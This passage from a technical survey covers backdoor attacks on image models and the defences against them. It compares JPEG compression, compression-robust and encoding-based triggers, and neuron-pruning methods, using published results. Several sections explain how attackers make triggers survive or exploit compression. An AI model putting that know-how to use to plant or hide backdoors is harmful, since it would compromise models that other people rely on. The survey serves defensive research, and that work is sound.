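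Compressing the training data is meant to stop the model from learning the backdoor. If JPEG erases the trigger from the poisoned images, the model never learns to connect it with the attacker's output. Users could then give the trained model uncompressed pictures, although it may handle them less well after training on compressed ones. This defence is useful only to people who train or fine-tune a model on data they don't fully trust. It does nothing about a backdoor already in the weights.

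The two forms of compression can also fail differently. If part of the trigger survives JPEG compression of the training images, the model learns to respond to that part. Compressing the inputs later would then probably achieve little, because the model has learned a trigger that withstands compression. Tests on training data therefore cannot show how well input compression would work, and Guo and colleagues did not test input compression on an upscaler that already had their backdoor.

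Successfully removing the trigger from the training data may still cause harm, because the wrong outputs remain. The model then learns to produce the attacker's picture from apparently ordinary inputs, with no trigger to distinguish these examples from the correct ones. Two studies of other attacks contain evidence of this effect, although neither tested compression.

The first is *BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which attacked upscalers that also receive a second, similar photograph from which to copy texture. The researchers put the trigger in this reference photograph and poisoned 20% of the training data. On the upscaler MASA-SR, a trigger that shifted the reference's colours failed. Outputs on triggered pictures scored 9.35 dB against the target on the main test set, compared with 30.8 dB for a photo-filter trigger. Yang and colleagues suggest that MASA-SR's normal training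 procedure caused the failure, because it randomly alters brightness and colour.

The failed attack also did the most damage to clean pictures on that test set, lowering PSNR from 25.9 dB for the untampered upscaler to 23.3 dB. The other five triggers left it between 24.5 and 25.0 dB. A developer who erased a trigger by compressing the data might see a similar loss, depending on the share of poisoned examples and how wrong their outputs are. BadSR's altered outputs would probably do less damage, because they have a PSNR of 29.0 dB against the correct pictures, compared with 5.3 dB for the outputs used in the bug attack.

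In *Parasite*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) attacked two Stable Diffusion image-to-image models. Their trigger hides a drawing in the DCT coefficients of the input, and the model then produces that drawing. When they made the hidden drawing extremely faint, the ASR fell and the FID of clean outputs became much worse. They believe the model's performance collapsed because it could no longer detect the trigger. They also state that information hidden in this way usually survives moderate compression, but they did not test this.

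### Image editors and ControlNet

In the TrojanEdit study, Guo and colleagues compressed the input images of backdoored diffusion-based image editors. The attack requires both a white 16×16-pixel square in the photograph and an exclamation mark in the instruction. When the target was a fixed picture, the attack success rate across four editors was between 95% and 100% without compression, and it remained above 85% as the researchers lowered the image quality from 100% to 60%.

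The rounding rule predicts this result. Wherever the square lies, it contains at least one complete 8×8 block, and JPEG stores a plain white block almost perfectly. The exclamation mark is text, so compression can't affect it. The small fall in ASR may come from blurring around the edges of the square, or from the difference between compressed photographs and the ones used in training. The test provides little evidence about faint triggers.

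The same researchers also planted WaNet, the warping trigger, in the four editors. Its ASR was 64% to 67% when the target was a fixed picture, but they did not report how it performed under compression. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because an ordinary invisible trigger in a diffusion editor is where compression might be expected to help. Triggers made with watermarking tools are a harder case, and Chen and colleagues found that theirs withstood JPEG well.

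Lapid and Dubin tested no defences for ControlNet, including compression, but they varied the strength of their logo trigger, which gives some idea of how far a defence would have to weaken it. In three of their four combinations of model and dataset, the score for explicit content rose steeply and levelled off once the logo reached about 40% of full strength. On faces with Stable Diffusion 2, the score rose more slowly and levelled off at about 0.7. JPEG would preserve most of the contrast of such a large logo, so it would be unlikely to weaken the logo by more than half.

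Another difficulty is that the logo reaches this ControlNet as part of an edge map, which software computes from the photograph. Lapid and Dubin show that the logo's outline stayed clear in the edge map even when the logo was at a tenth of full strength. Compressing the photograph would have to remove that outline, and sharp outlines are among the features that JPEG preserves best. Removing it by compressing the edge map would be no easier, because the map consists of strong lines on a plain background.

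Raising the strength setting found in many diffusion tools can also suppress a trigger in the input picture. This setting controls how much noise the software adds to the picture before the model redraws it. Chen, Pan and colleagues found that their hidden drawing was clearly visible in the output at a strength of 0.2 and still identifiable at 0.6. Above 0.8 it disappeared, and the output looked like a normal image. At such a high strength, the model also keeps little of the user's photograph, so this defence suits people who want a loose variation rather than a precise edit.

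### The cost in clean quality

The only figures for clean performance at several quality factors come from Li and colleagues' traffic-sign classifiers, which used 64×64-pixel pictures. Compression at quality 90 lowered one classifier's clean accuracy from 99.1% to 99.0%. At quality 75, three classifiers with different backdoors lost 2.3, 4.4 and 6.3 points, and at quality 50 the losses were between 6.4 and 9.1 points. Since quality 90 also reduced FTrojan's ASR to 25.6%, mild compression seems worthwhile for a classifier facing that trigger.

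No study of a backdoored image-to-image model reports comparable numbers. Each reports clean quality without compression, using its own measure, and most do not report it with compression.

| Study | Models | Clean quality of the backdoored model, no compression | Clean quality under compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I2I Backdoor* | Five denoisers | SSIM 0.875 to 0.915 | Curves only |
| Guo and colleagues (BadSR) | Five upscalers | PSNR 28.6 to 30.0 dB | No figures |
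| Guo and colleagues (TrojanEdit) | Four diffusion editors | CLIP similarity to the original photograph 80% to 84% | No figures |
| Yang and colleagues | MASA-SR, a reference-based upscaler | PSNR 23.3 to 25.0 dB | No compression test |
| Chen and colleagues (Parasite) | Two Stable Diffusion models | FID 44.3 to 51.4 | No compression test |
| Lapid and Dubin | ControlNet on two Stable Diffusion versions | SSIM 0.25 to 0.43 | No compression test |

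The classifier figures poorly predict how much quality a restorer would lose to compression. A classifier's accuracy does not change until compression changes the class it predicts for a picture, whereas every small error in a restorer's output affects SSIM and PSNR. On the DIV2K pictures, the BadSR backdoor lowered PSNR by less than 0.2 dB on all five upscaling networks. A defence that lowered PSNR by even 0.5 dB would harm ordinary pictures more than the backdoor does, although it might still be worthwhile if the backdoor's output were dangerous.

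Editing models may tolerate compression better because they redraw much of the picture anyway. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues edited photographs compressed at quality 65, and the results looked convincing. But judging by eye may miss losses that matter to users, such as changes to a face or small lettering in a part of the photograph they wanted to keep.

The range of quality levels tested also matters. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues criticise the tests of Glaze, a tool that adds noise to artworks to prevent models from imitating an artist's style, because its makers tried only three quality levels, between 20 and 10. They recommend testing between 95 and 65, since heavier compression can damage a picture so much that a failed imitation is little evidence that the noise works. Backdoor tests have the same problem, because a low ASR at quality 10 may only mean that the picture is too damaged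 for the model to use. A sweep over the milder range would be informative if it measured clean outputs as well as the ASR. The TrojanEdit sweep covers most of that range but reports only the ASR.

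## Triggers that survive compression

Researchers have built several backdoor attacks, mostly against image classifiers, that are designed to survive compression. Only one, which uses watermarks as triggers, targets an image generator.

### Training on compressed copies

Xue and colleagues reused the triggers from their tests of ordinary backdoors but changed the training. They added JPEG, JPEG2000 and WebP copies of the triggered pictures to the training data, all labelled with the target class. An extra term in the training loss penalised any difference between the network's internal features for a triggered picture and for its compressed copy. This term compared features in the last one or two layers, because earlier layers react more to the fine detail that compression alters. The classifier learns to treat whatever remains of the trigger after compression as the whole trigger.

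The table gives the ASR after JPEG at quality 50, with and without this training.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary | CIFAR-10 classifier, adapted | Face classifier, ordinary | Face classifier, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 6.6% | 98.8% | 11.5% | 81.8% |
| "TEST" logo | 85.6% | 99.4% | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| Computed patch | 54.7% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 99.7% |

The noise trigger gained most, reaching an ASR of 97.7% to 98.9% on CIFAR-10 across the three formats. Clean accuracy was about one point lower, at 83.4% compared with 84.4% for an untampered classifier. The attacker also doesn't need many compressed copies. With 1,000 uncompressed triggered pictures in the training set, adding 300 compressed ones gave an ASR of 75% after JPEG compression, and adding 600 gave 95%.

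This kind of training can only teach a model to recognise what remains of the trigger after compression. On the face classifier, the noise trigger performed poorly at quality factors below 50, probably because too little of it remained. On CIFAR-10, the adapted attack worked almost as well on compressed pictures as on uncompressed ones at any quality factor above 30. Xue and colleagues argue that the weakness at low quality hardly matters to an attacker, who would not compress pictures that heavily, but a defender might do so if the model can still perform its task on the compressed pictures.

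A user could also switch to a format that the attacker did not expect. Xue and colleagues tested this by training with JPEG copies only. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 67.9% for JPEG2000 images and 72.4% for WebP images, and results were similar for the face classifier. Changing the format lowered the ASR by about 30 points, but the attack was still far stronger than the ordinary one.

The method requires control over the training loss, so it suits an attacker who publishes a finished model but not one who only contributes training data. It does not require the model to be a classifier, so an image editor backdoored to output a fixed picture would probably learn compressed triggers in the same way, although Xue and colleagues did not test one.

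### Coarser patterns

JPEG discards fine detail first, so an attacker can also make the trigger coarser. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of a coarser trigger. Its attack on classifiers adds a faint checkerboard to a few training pictures and leaves their labels correct.

They chose the pattern by asking which fixed change would stand out most from the natural variation among photographs. For a pattern δ of strength α, their measure of how far the triggered pictures separate from clean ones is

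separation = ½ · α² · δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ is the covariance of pixel values in natural images. The measure is large when the pattern changes pictures in a way that photographs rarely vary by themselves. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to match, so a pattern in which every pixel differs from its neighbours scores highest under a simple model of smoothness. That pattern is the single-pixel checkerboard. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20 of the 50,000 training pictures gave an ASR of 95.7%.

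The property that makes this trigger easy to learn also makes it vulnerable to compression, so Yang and colleagues tested a coarser version built from 2×2-pixel squares. With the same 20 poisoned pictures and no compression, this version reached only 33.9%, so they raised the number of poisoned pictures to 100. On IN-100, a set of 224×224-pixel photographs in 100 classes, they raised it from 520 to 650.

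They then applied JPEG at four quality factors. In the table, the "normal" trigger has its training strength of ±10 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and ±16 on IN-100. An attacker can also choose a "stronger" trigger when using it, which is ±20 on CIFAR-10 and ±24 on IN-100.

| Classifier and JPEG quality | Clean accuracy | Fine checkerboard: normal / stronger | 2×2 checkerboard: normal / stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
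| CIFAR-10, 50 | 89.7% | 0.9% / 1.0% | 3.1% / 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 75 | 91.5% | 0.8% / 0.8% | 23.9% / 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 85 | 92.4% | 0.6% / 0.6% | 47.5% / 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 95 | 93.9% | 44.8% / 89.2% | 52.8% / 98.0% |
| IN-100, 50 | 68.0% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20.7% / 67.9% |
| IN-100, 75 | 69.4% | 0.2% / 0.2% | 31.6% / 82.5% |
| IN-100, 85 | 69.5% | 0.2% / 0.2% | 40.8% / 85.7% |
| IN-100, 95 | 69.3% | 53.7% / 76.0% | 50.1% / 88.0% |

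The clean accuracies are for the classifiers with the fine trigger; those with the coarse one differ by at most 0.3 points. Without compression, the same classifiers scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 69.9% on IN-100. JPEG compression at quality 85 stops the attack that uses the fine checkerboard, and lowers clean accuracy by about two points on small pictures and less than half a point on larger ones. With the coarse 2×2 trigger, the attack remains usable even at quality 50 if the attacker strengthens the trigger. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pattern, because the coarse version also had more poisoned pictures.

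The rounding rule predicts that a pattern of ±10 on a plain background should survive even at quality 50, but the fine checkerboard fared worse. This may be because the classifier was trained on compressed pictures. In a companion test, the CIFAR-10 classifier kept a clean accuracy of 88.4% after a filter replaced each pixel with the average of its 5×5 neighbourhood, which is unlikely on 32×32 pictures unless it had also trained on filtered ones. If Yang and colleagues compressed the training pictures too, JPEG may have prevented the 20 poisoned examples from planting the backdoor at all, and the table would be weaker evidence about compressing the inputs of a finished model.

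Blurring gave similar results. A moderate Gaussian blur reduced the fine trigger's attack success rate to 0.7% on CIFAR-10, but the 2×2 version kept a rate of 70.8% at normal strength.

Yang and colleagues also built a defence that knows the fine trigger exactly. If Q is the checkerboard of +1 and −1 values and x is the picture, the software estimates how much checkerboard the picture contains and subtracts it:

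c = ⟨x, Q⟩ / ‖Q‖², then x′ = x − c · Q

The ASR fell to 50.0% on CIFAR-10 and 53.3% on IN-100, but doubling the trigger's strength raised it to 89.2% and 84.6%. Clipping is probably why the subtraction did not remove the checkerboard completely. In areas that are almost white or black, half of the pattern falls outside the valid pixel range and is lost, so subtracting a full checkerboard leaves a residue there. A stronger trigger causes more clipping and so leaves more residue.

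### Watermarks as triggers in an image editor

The watermark attack on InstructPix2Pix is the best evidence on how compression affects invisible triggers in a diffusion-based editor. Chen and colleagues took their trigger from existing watermarking tools, in which a neural network hides a 100-bit message in a photograph. They trained the editor to return the target whenever one particular message was present. The paper describes training on undistorted watermarked photographs, so any resistance to JPEG comes from the watermark itself.

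They tested the two stronger watermarks against eight distortions, each at the strength used in WAVES, a benchmark for watermark robustness. The table also gives the false trigger rate.

| Distortion | StegaStamp: ASR | StegaStamp: false triggers | RoSteALS: ASR | RoSteALS: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 0.3% |
| Erasing part of the picture | 92.6% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 1.5% |
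| JPEG | 85.1% | 8.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 61.8% | 0.3% |
| Brightness | 77.7% | 0.0% | 75.5% | 0.4% |
| Contrast | 68.1% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 0.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 20.1% | 0.0% | 18.6% | 0.2% |
| Cropping and resizing | 19.7% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Rotation | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

JPEG compression lowered the attack success rate by 10.5 points for StegaStamp and 2.1 points for RoSteALS. It also triggered the StegaStamp backdoor on 8.3% of clean photographs, which had never happened without compression. Compressing every photograph before using the StegaStamp editor would therefore block about one attack in ten but ruin about one ordinary edit in twelve. Chen and colleagues don't explain the false triggers. Compression may change some clean photographs in ways that the editor has learned to associate with the watermark.

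The strength of the watermarks helps to explain why JPEG fails. StegaStamp's average PSNR of 31.9 dB corresponds to a typical change of six or seven levels out of 255 at each pixel, and RoSteALS changes pixels by about ten. At that strength, any part of the pattern more than a few pixels wide is much too strong for JPEG's rounding to remove. Chen and colleagues explain how well a trigger works by how far the watermark moves the latent. In their measurements, StegaStamp moved it furthest and gave the most reliable backdoor. VINE was the least visible of the three watermarks, at 37.9 dB, and also the weakest trigger, with an ASR of 55.2% before any distortion. An attacker who wants a fainter watermark may therefore have to accept a less reliable backdoor.

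Blur, cropping and rotation all worked much better than JPEG, but each would damage an ordinary editing request.

Blur removes detail that the editor cannot recover. If a user asks it to turn a summer street into a snowy one, they expect shop signs and faces to stay sharp, and the editor can only copy them from the photograph it receives. After a local edit, such as changing the colour of a coat, the user could paste the untouched areas of the original back into the result, but this would not help with an edit that changes the whole scene.

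Cropping discards the edges of the photograph and enlarges the rest, so the edited picture loses the original framing. In a group portrait, someone at the edge might disappear. The user could edit the cropped part and place it back inside the original, but a new sky or painting style would then stop at a visible border.

Rotation is the most promising of these, because the user can rotate the edited picture back afterwards. Rotating it back cannot activate the backdoor, since the picture does not go through the model again. But rotating by an angle such as 20° leaves empty corners or forces a crop, and resampling the pixels twice softens the picture. The editor may also be worse at following instructions about the sky or the ground when the scene is tilted. A quarter turn would avoid the resampling, but its effect on the watermark and the edit is unknown.

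Chen and colleagues measured only the ASR and the false trigger rate under distortion, so they give no figures for these side effects. *BadDet+* reports that any heavy change to the input typically lowers ASR modestly and harms normal performance substantially, though it tested only JPEG compression on object detectors. For the watermarked editor, by contrast, the fall in ASR is large. An attacker might recover some of that loss by training on blurred or rotated watermarked photographs, much as Xue and colleagues trained on compressed ones.

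Chen and colleagues present the backdoor partly as a form of protection. Owners could watermark their photographs so that an editing model does not alter them. Photographs are compressed when people share them, so the watermark's resistance to JPEG is useful for this purpose, though it is easily defeated by rotation.

### Hiding the trigger in the encoding

Some codecs support region-of-interest coding, which lets the encoder use more data for chosen parts of a picture. The resulting file is valid and opens normally in an unmodified decoder. Li and colleagues used this feature in two attacks on classifiers, both aimed at people who train on pictures they download in compressed form.

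Li and colleagues' first method helps existing triggers survive compression. The attacker sets the encoder to preserve the areas with the most high-frequency detail, where faint triggers tend to sit. With a neural-network codec and a CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the ASR of FTrojan from 12.5% to 94.9%, of BppAttack from 44.2% to 96.2%, and of WaNet from 77.6% to 98.4%. Part of the effect comes from the encoding pattern. When they left out the original trigger but kept the special encoding, the ASR was still 41% to 48%, compared with below 1% without either.

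This protection lasts only until someone compresses the image again, as FTrojan's failure in the traffic-sign recompression test shows. A user who compresses every input would therefore defeat it, if the model can tolerate the loss of detail.

Their second method creates the trigger during compression, without altering the picture beforehand. The encoder divides each poisoned picture into a checkerboard and gives more data to every other square. After decoding, those squares contain slightly more fine detail than the rest, and the classifier learns this uneven sharpness as the trigger. With ordinary JPEG as the codec, the attack success rate was between 97.2% and 100% across four network designs and three datasets. The files were only about 3% larger than normal.

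Recompression weakens this trigger by removing the extra detail, but does not stop it. On traffic signs, a pattern of four large squares had an ASR of 79.6% after a second JPEG compression at quality 50, 95.7% at quality 75 and 97.1% at quality 90. A pattern of 64 smaller squares had slightly lower ASRs of 73.3%, 88.9% and 96.6%. The strongest compression, at quality 50, also reduced clean accuracy.

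A defender may do better by looking for the pattern. Li and colleagues trained a simple detector on the frequency content of the pictures and measured its average accuracy on triggered and clean ones, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 86.9% on the four-square pattern and 71.0% on the 64-square pattern, so the coarser trigger was harder to erase but easier to detect. But the detector has to be trained on the pattern it is looking for. When trained on the 64-square pattern and tested on the four-square one, it scored only 60.5%.

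The attack depends on the attacker controlling how the files are encoded, both when poisoning the data and when using the trigger. Many websites re-encode uploaded pictures, which would act like the recompression test. Li and colleagues did not test the method on image generators.

### When JPEG is the trigger

Duan, Hua and colleagues, in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, used JPEG compression itself as the trigger. Their backdoored classifiers behave normally on uncompressed pictures but return the attacker's label for any JPEG-compressed picture. Compressing every input as a defence would therefore activate the backdoor every time.

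The attacker controls training and shows the classifier clean pictures with their correct labels, alongside compressed copies with the target label. A model trained on a single compression setting learns the artifacts of that setting. When Duan and colleagues used the standard table for quality 90 throughout training, the backdoor responded much less reliably to other quality factors. They solved this by adjusting the quantisation table together with the classifier during training, so that the classifier learned what different settings have in common.

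The backdoor was tested on classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. Clean pictures compressed with standard JPEG at quality 90 produced the target label more than 97.5% of the time, and the rate was above 99% at lower settings down to quality 10. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point. JPEG2000, reducing the number of colours and adding noise did not activate the backdoor. Under all three changes, the target label appeared for 9.8% of digits, 0.6% of traffic signs and 28.1% of faces, about the rates expected if only pictures already in the target class received it.

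A backdoor triggered by JPEG compression alone is easy to notice. Most photographs people upload are already JPEGs, so an image editor with this backdoor would fail constantly. A user could find the problem without knowing anything about the trigger, by running a few clean pictures through the model with and without compression. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users might activate the backdoor by accident, and suggest making it respond only when a picture contains a secret trigger and has also been through JPEG compression. That version would pass the user's check, and compressing inputs as a defence would meet the second condition.

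Li and colleagues tested a simplified version of the attack in which all the training pictures, clean and poisoned, were compressed the same way. The ASR was 27.1% on CIFAR-10 and 28.6% on faces, because the clean pictures then had compression artifacts too. Their version used a fixed JPEG setting and omitted the joint adjustment of the quantisation table, so the figures do not show how the original attack would perform. Still, the result suggests that anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model on data from others could take the simple precaution of compressing every picture the same way.

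### Evidence that planning for JPEG can fail

An attacker who knows about the defence does not always overcome it. The clearest example is *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026), which attacked π0, a model that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into robot arm movements. π0 uses flow matching, and the pictures steer every step from noise to movement, much as an input picture does in an image-editing model.

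The attack uses an adversarial patch to disrupt an untampered model, so it involves no backdoor. The patch is a 32×32-pixel square that covers about 2% of the image from the robot's wrist camera. Tae and Lee count an attack as successful when the robot fails a task that it would otherwise complete. Without compression, the patch caused almost every such task to fail. Typically, the gripper closed at once, long before the arm had reached any object.

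They then compressed the camera pictures on four groups of simulated tasks. At quality 75 and above, the patch remained largely effective on two groups, with attack success rates of 75% to 100%, and its success rate varied between 38% and 94% on a third. At quality 50 and below, the rate on those three groups fell to between 0% and 12%. On the fourth group, which has longer tasks, it never fell below 16%, even at quality 10. Without the patch, the robot still completed 71% to 100% of its tasks under compression, so the defence did not work merely by breaking the model.

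The adaptive attack included JPEG compression when computing the patch. This raised the success rate at quality 50 from 2% for the original patch to 28.7%. Tae and Lee conclude that compression can be a simple mitigation that needs no training, but does not fully protect against an attacker who knows about it. They report this result at only one quality setting, and a more thorough attack might succeed more often.

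The result transfers only partly to backdoors. The attacker in this test could change the patch but not the model, so the patch had to keep its precise effect on a fixed network after compression. A backdoor attacker has a much easier problem, because they can train the network to respond to whatever the compression leaves. This probably explains why Xue and colleagues restored their noise trigger almost completely on CIFAR-10, and why Tae and Lee recovered so little.

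Attackers who can only poison training data are in a weaker position. Li and colleagues adapted Narcissus, a faint trigger for classifiers, by including a neural-network codec in the process that computes it. On traffic signs compressed with that codec, the ASR rose from 23.5% to 67.5%. With another neural codec, the adapted trigger's ASR was only 11.1%. Li and colleagues caution that this result covers one trigger and one pair of codecs. If the pattern holds more widely, someone who trains on untrusted images would benefit from compressing them in a format the attacker is unlikely to have anticipated.

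## How activation-based pruning chooses what to remove

A trigger that survives compression still has to change the activations inside the model to affect its output. Pruning switches off the neurons responsible. Choosing these neurons is hard because the user normally has clean data but no example of the trigger.

Pruning a convolutional network usually means removing channels. A channel is one filter together with the map of values it produces across the image, and papers on backdoors often call it a neuron. According to *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), most methods leave the weights unchanged and multiply each channel's map by a mask as the network runs. A mask of 0 disables the channel and a mask of 1 has no effect, so the user can easily undo a bad choice. All these methods assume that a limited set of channels causes the backdoor.

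### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built their defence on an earlier finding that triggered inputs activate neurons that stay dormant on clean ones. A network that learns a backdoor without getting worse at its normal job must have had spare capacity, and the dormant neurons are where that capacity lies. Removing them should therefore disable the backdoor at little cost. The procedure has four steps:

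1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.
3. After each removal, measure accuracy on clean inputs, and stop when it falls below a limit set in advance.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network briefly on clean data.

Liu and colleagues tested this on three backdoored networks. The first recognised faces and was triggered by a particular pair of sunglasses. The second recognised spoken digits and was triggered by a noise pattern. The third detected traffic signs and misread any sign with a sticky note on it. The researchers pruned only the last convolutional layer, because later layers encode features more sparsely and pruning there has more effect on the network's behaviour.

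Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that responded only to the trigger, and the ASR fell sharply while clean accuracy held. Finally, it removed neurons needed to classify clean inputs, and clean accuracy began to drop. The ASR collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. A user without the trigger cannot measure the ASR, so the stopping rule relies on clean accuracy. With a limit of four percentage points of lost accuracy, pruning alone cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

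Fine-tuning after pruning repairs the damage to normal performance. Fine-tuning alone is less dependable, because gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates the neuron. Clean data never activate a fully dormant backdoor neuron, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves it unchanged. Pruning removes these neurons before fine-tuning adjusts the rest.

| Network | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
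|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% / 97.8% |
| Speech recognition | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0% / 98.8% |
| Traffic-sign detection | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% / 87.3% |

Any misreading of the traffic sign counted as a success for the attacker, which partly explains the higher figure. Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor completely, so some of the backdoor neurons were probably slightly active on clean faces. Fine-tuning took a few minutes on high-end graphics processors, whereas training a large network from scratch took days.

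### Low clean activation or a strong response to the trigger

It is easy to confuse fine-pruning with a later method that also ranks neurons by activation but looks for something different. Fine-pruning removes neurons with low activation on clean inputs. The later method removes neurons whose activation changes most when the trigger is present. Let h_k(x) be the activation of channel k on input x, averaged over all positions in the picture. Let x₁ to x_N be clean inputs, and x′₁ to x′_N the same inputs with the trigger added. The dormancy score used in fine-pruning is

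A_k = (1/N) · Σ h_k(x_i), removing the smallest first

and the response score is

D_k = | (1/N) · Σ h_k(x_i) − (1/N) · Σ h_k(x′_i) |, removing the largest first

*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) describes the response score in its account of Neural Cleanse, a defence for classifiers. Since the real trigger is unknown, the defender first reconstructs a likely one from the model, then prunes until the backdoor no longer works, using the reconstructed trigger to test the result. Fine-pruning instead stops when clean accuracy has dropped too far, whether or not the backdoor is gone.

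Under either method, pruning should not start with the neurons that are most active on clean data. Normal image generation depends mostly on those neurons, so the model would no longer generate images properly long before pruning reached a dormant backdoor.

The response score uses an absolute difference, so it also picks out neurons that the trigger silences. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. The dormancy score would usually miss such neurons because they are active on clean data.

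Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, use a measure similar to the response score, called trigger-activated change. For each image, they take the size of the difference between a channel's clean and triggered maps, then average these sizes over the images. A channel that rises on half the images and falls on the other half therefore still scores highly, whereas the two changes would cancel in D_k. They use this measure only to study backdoors, because a defender doesn't have the trigger needed to compute it.

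### A five-channel example

Suppose a layer has five channels, with the average activations on clean inputs shown in the table below. In case A, channel 5 carries the backdoor. In case B, the backdoor is in channel 2, which also helps process clean inputs.

| Channel | Clean average | Triggered average, case A | Triggered average, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
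| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.02 |

In case A, channel 5 has the lowest clean average, 0.02, and the largest change, 1.58, so it ranks first for removal on both scores. Removing it eliminates the backdoor and about 1% of the layer's total clean activation of 2.07.

In case B the dormancy score helps little, because fine-pruning removes channels 5, 4 and 3 before it reaches channel 2. Those three hold 23% of the clean activation (0.47), and none of them is involved in the backdoor. Removing channel 2 as well brings the loss of clean activation to 57%. A sensible limit on lost quality would probably stop the pruning at channel 3 or earlier, leaving the backdoor intact.

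The response score identifies channel 2 because it is the only channel in the layer whose response changes (by 0.8). Pruning it also removes 34% of the clean activation, because the channel helps process clean inputs too. Fine-tuning might recover some of that loss by shifting this processing to other channels. It could also weaken the backdoor without pruning, because clean data activate channel 2 and so its weights can change.

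A channel's share of activation is only a rough guide to its importance, because the next layer applies its own weights to each channel. A channel averaging 0.05 with a weight of 20 contributes as much as one averaging 1 with a weight of 1. A channel with low average activation can matter a great deal to normal output, so fine-pruning measures accuracy after each removal.

Something like case B arose in *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), a study of classifiers built from spiking neurons, which communicate in discrete pulses. The researchers removed neurons in order of their firing rate on clean data, stopped after losing four points of accuracy, and did not fine-tune afterwards. The ASR did not change in three tests. In the others it fell by at most 28 points, and results varied so much between runs that the largest falls may have been due to chance. The researchers argue that because the poisoned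 training examples had correct labels, the network learned the trigger with neurons that clean examples already used, leaving no dormant ones to remove.

A backdoor can also be spread across many channels. If the rise of 1.6 in case A were shared equally among 16 channels, each would rise by only 0.1, and none would stand out on either score. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, found something similar in models that answer questions about pictures. Backdoor training had redirected a few directions in the weights, each a combination of many individual weights. Removing those directions brought the ASR to zero, but fine-pruning and two other pruning methods, adapted from classifiers, left those directions with at least 93% of their strength. These models generate text, so the result may not hold for image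 generators, but it raises the question of whether single neurons are the right thing to remove.

### Scores that need no trigger

Two other pruning methods try to find trigger-responsive neurons indirectly, one from the weights alone and the other by disturbing the model.

Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), from Zheng and colleagues, uses no data at all. A Lipschitz constant is the largest change in output that a function can produce per unit of change in its input. A channel that reacts strongly to a small trigger should have a high one. The exact value is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper limit. Within a layer, channels can be compared by the spectral norm σ of their own weights, which is the most those weights can stretch any input. CLP removes channel k if

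σ(W_k) > μ + u · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σ across the layer, and u is a setting chosen by the user. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for a set of larger pictures. The best value varied with the network, and was about 9 for one older design. In a classifier with a known backdoor, the channels that changed most when they added the trigger usually had unusually high scores. The whole calculation took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

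Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) comes from Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. They found that small changes to a network's neurons could set off its backdoor without any trigger. A backdoor neuron is nearly silent on clean inputs, but scaling its weights and bias up slightly can wake it, and a backdoored classifier then tends to give the attacker's label to clean pictures. ANP searches for the scaling, within a limit ε, that does most damage on clean data. It then learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each neuron by minimising

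α · L(masked network) + (1 − α) · L(masked network under the worst scaling)

where L is the loss on clean data and α sets the balance between normal performance and resistance to disturbance. Finally, it removes neurons whose mask falls below a threshold. The network in their tests had 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, and with so few values to learn, 500 clean images were enough.

The two published comparisons of these methods conflict. Both papers tested backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design with 500 clean images, but their attacks overlapped only partly.

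| Method | Average remaining ASR, Wu and Wang (6 attacks) | Average remaining ASR, Zheng and colleagues (7 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| ANP | 1.2% | 18.2% |
| CLP | Not tested | 2.8% |

Each team's own method performed best in its own tests. Most of ANP's poor average in the later paper comes from one attack, which shifts every class to the next one and still had an ASR of 86.2% after pruning. Fine-pruning's results varied even more. Against the same clean-label attack, it left an ASR of 3.4% in Wu and Wang's tests and 93.2% in those of Zheng and colleagues. Differences in how each team set up the attack and the pruning probably explain the gap, so a single published figure for any of these methods is weak evidence of how well it works.

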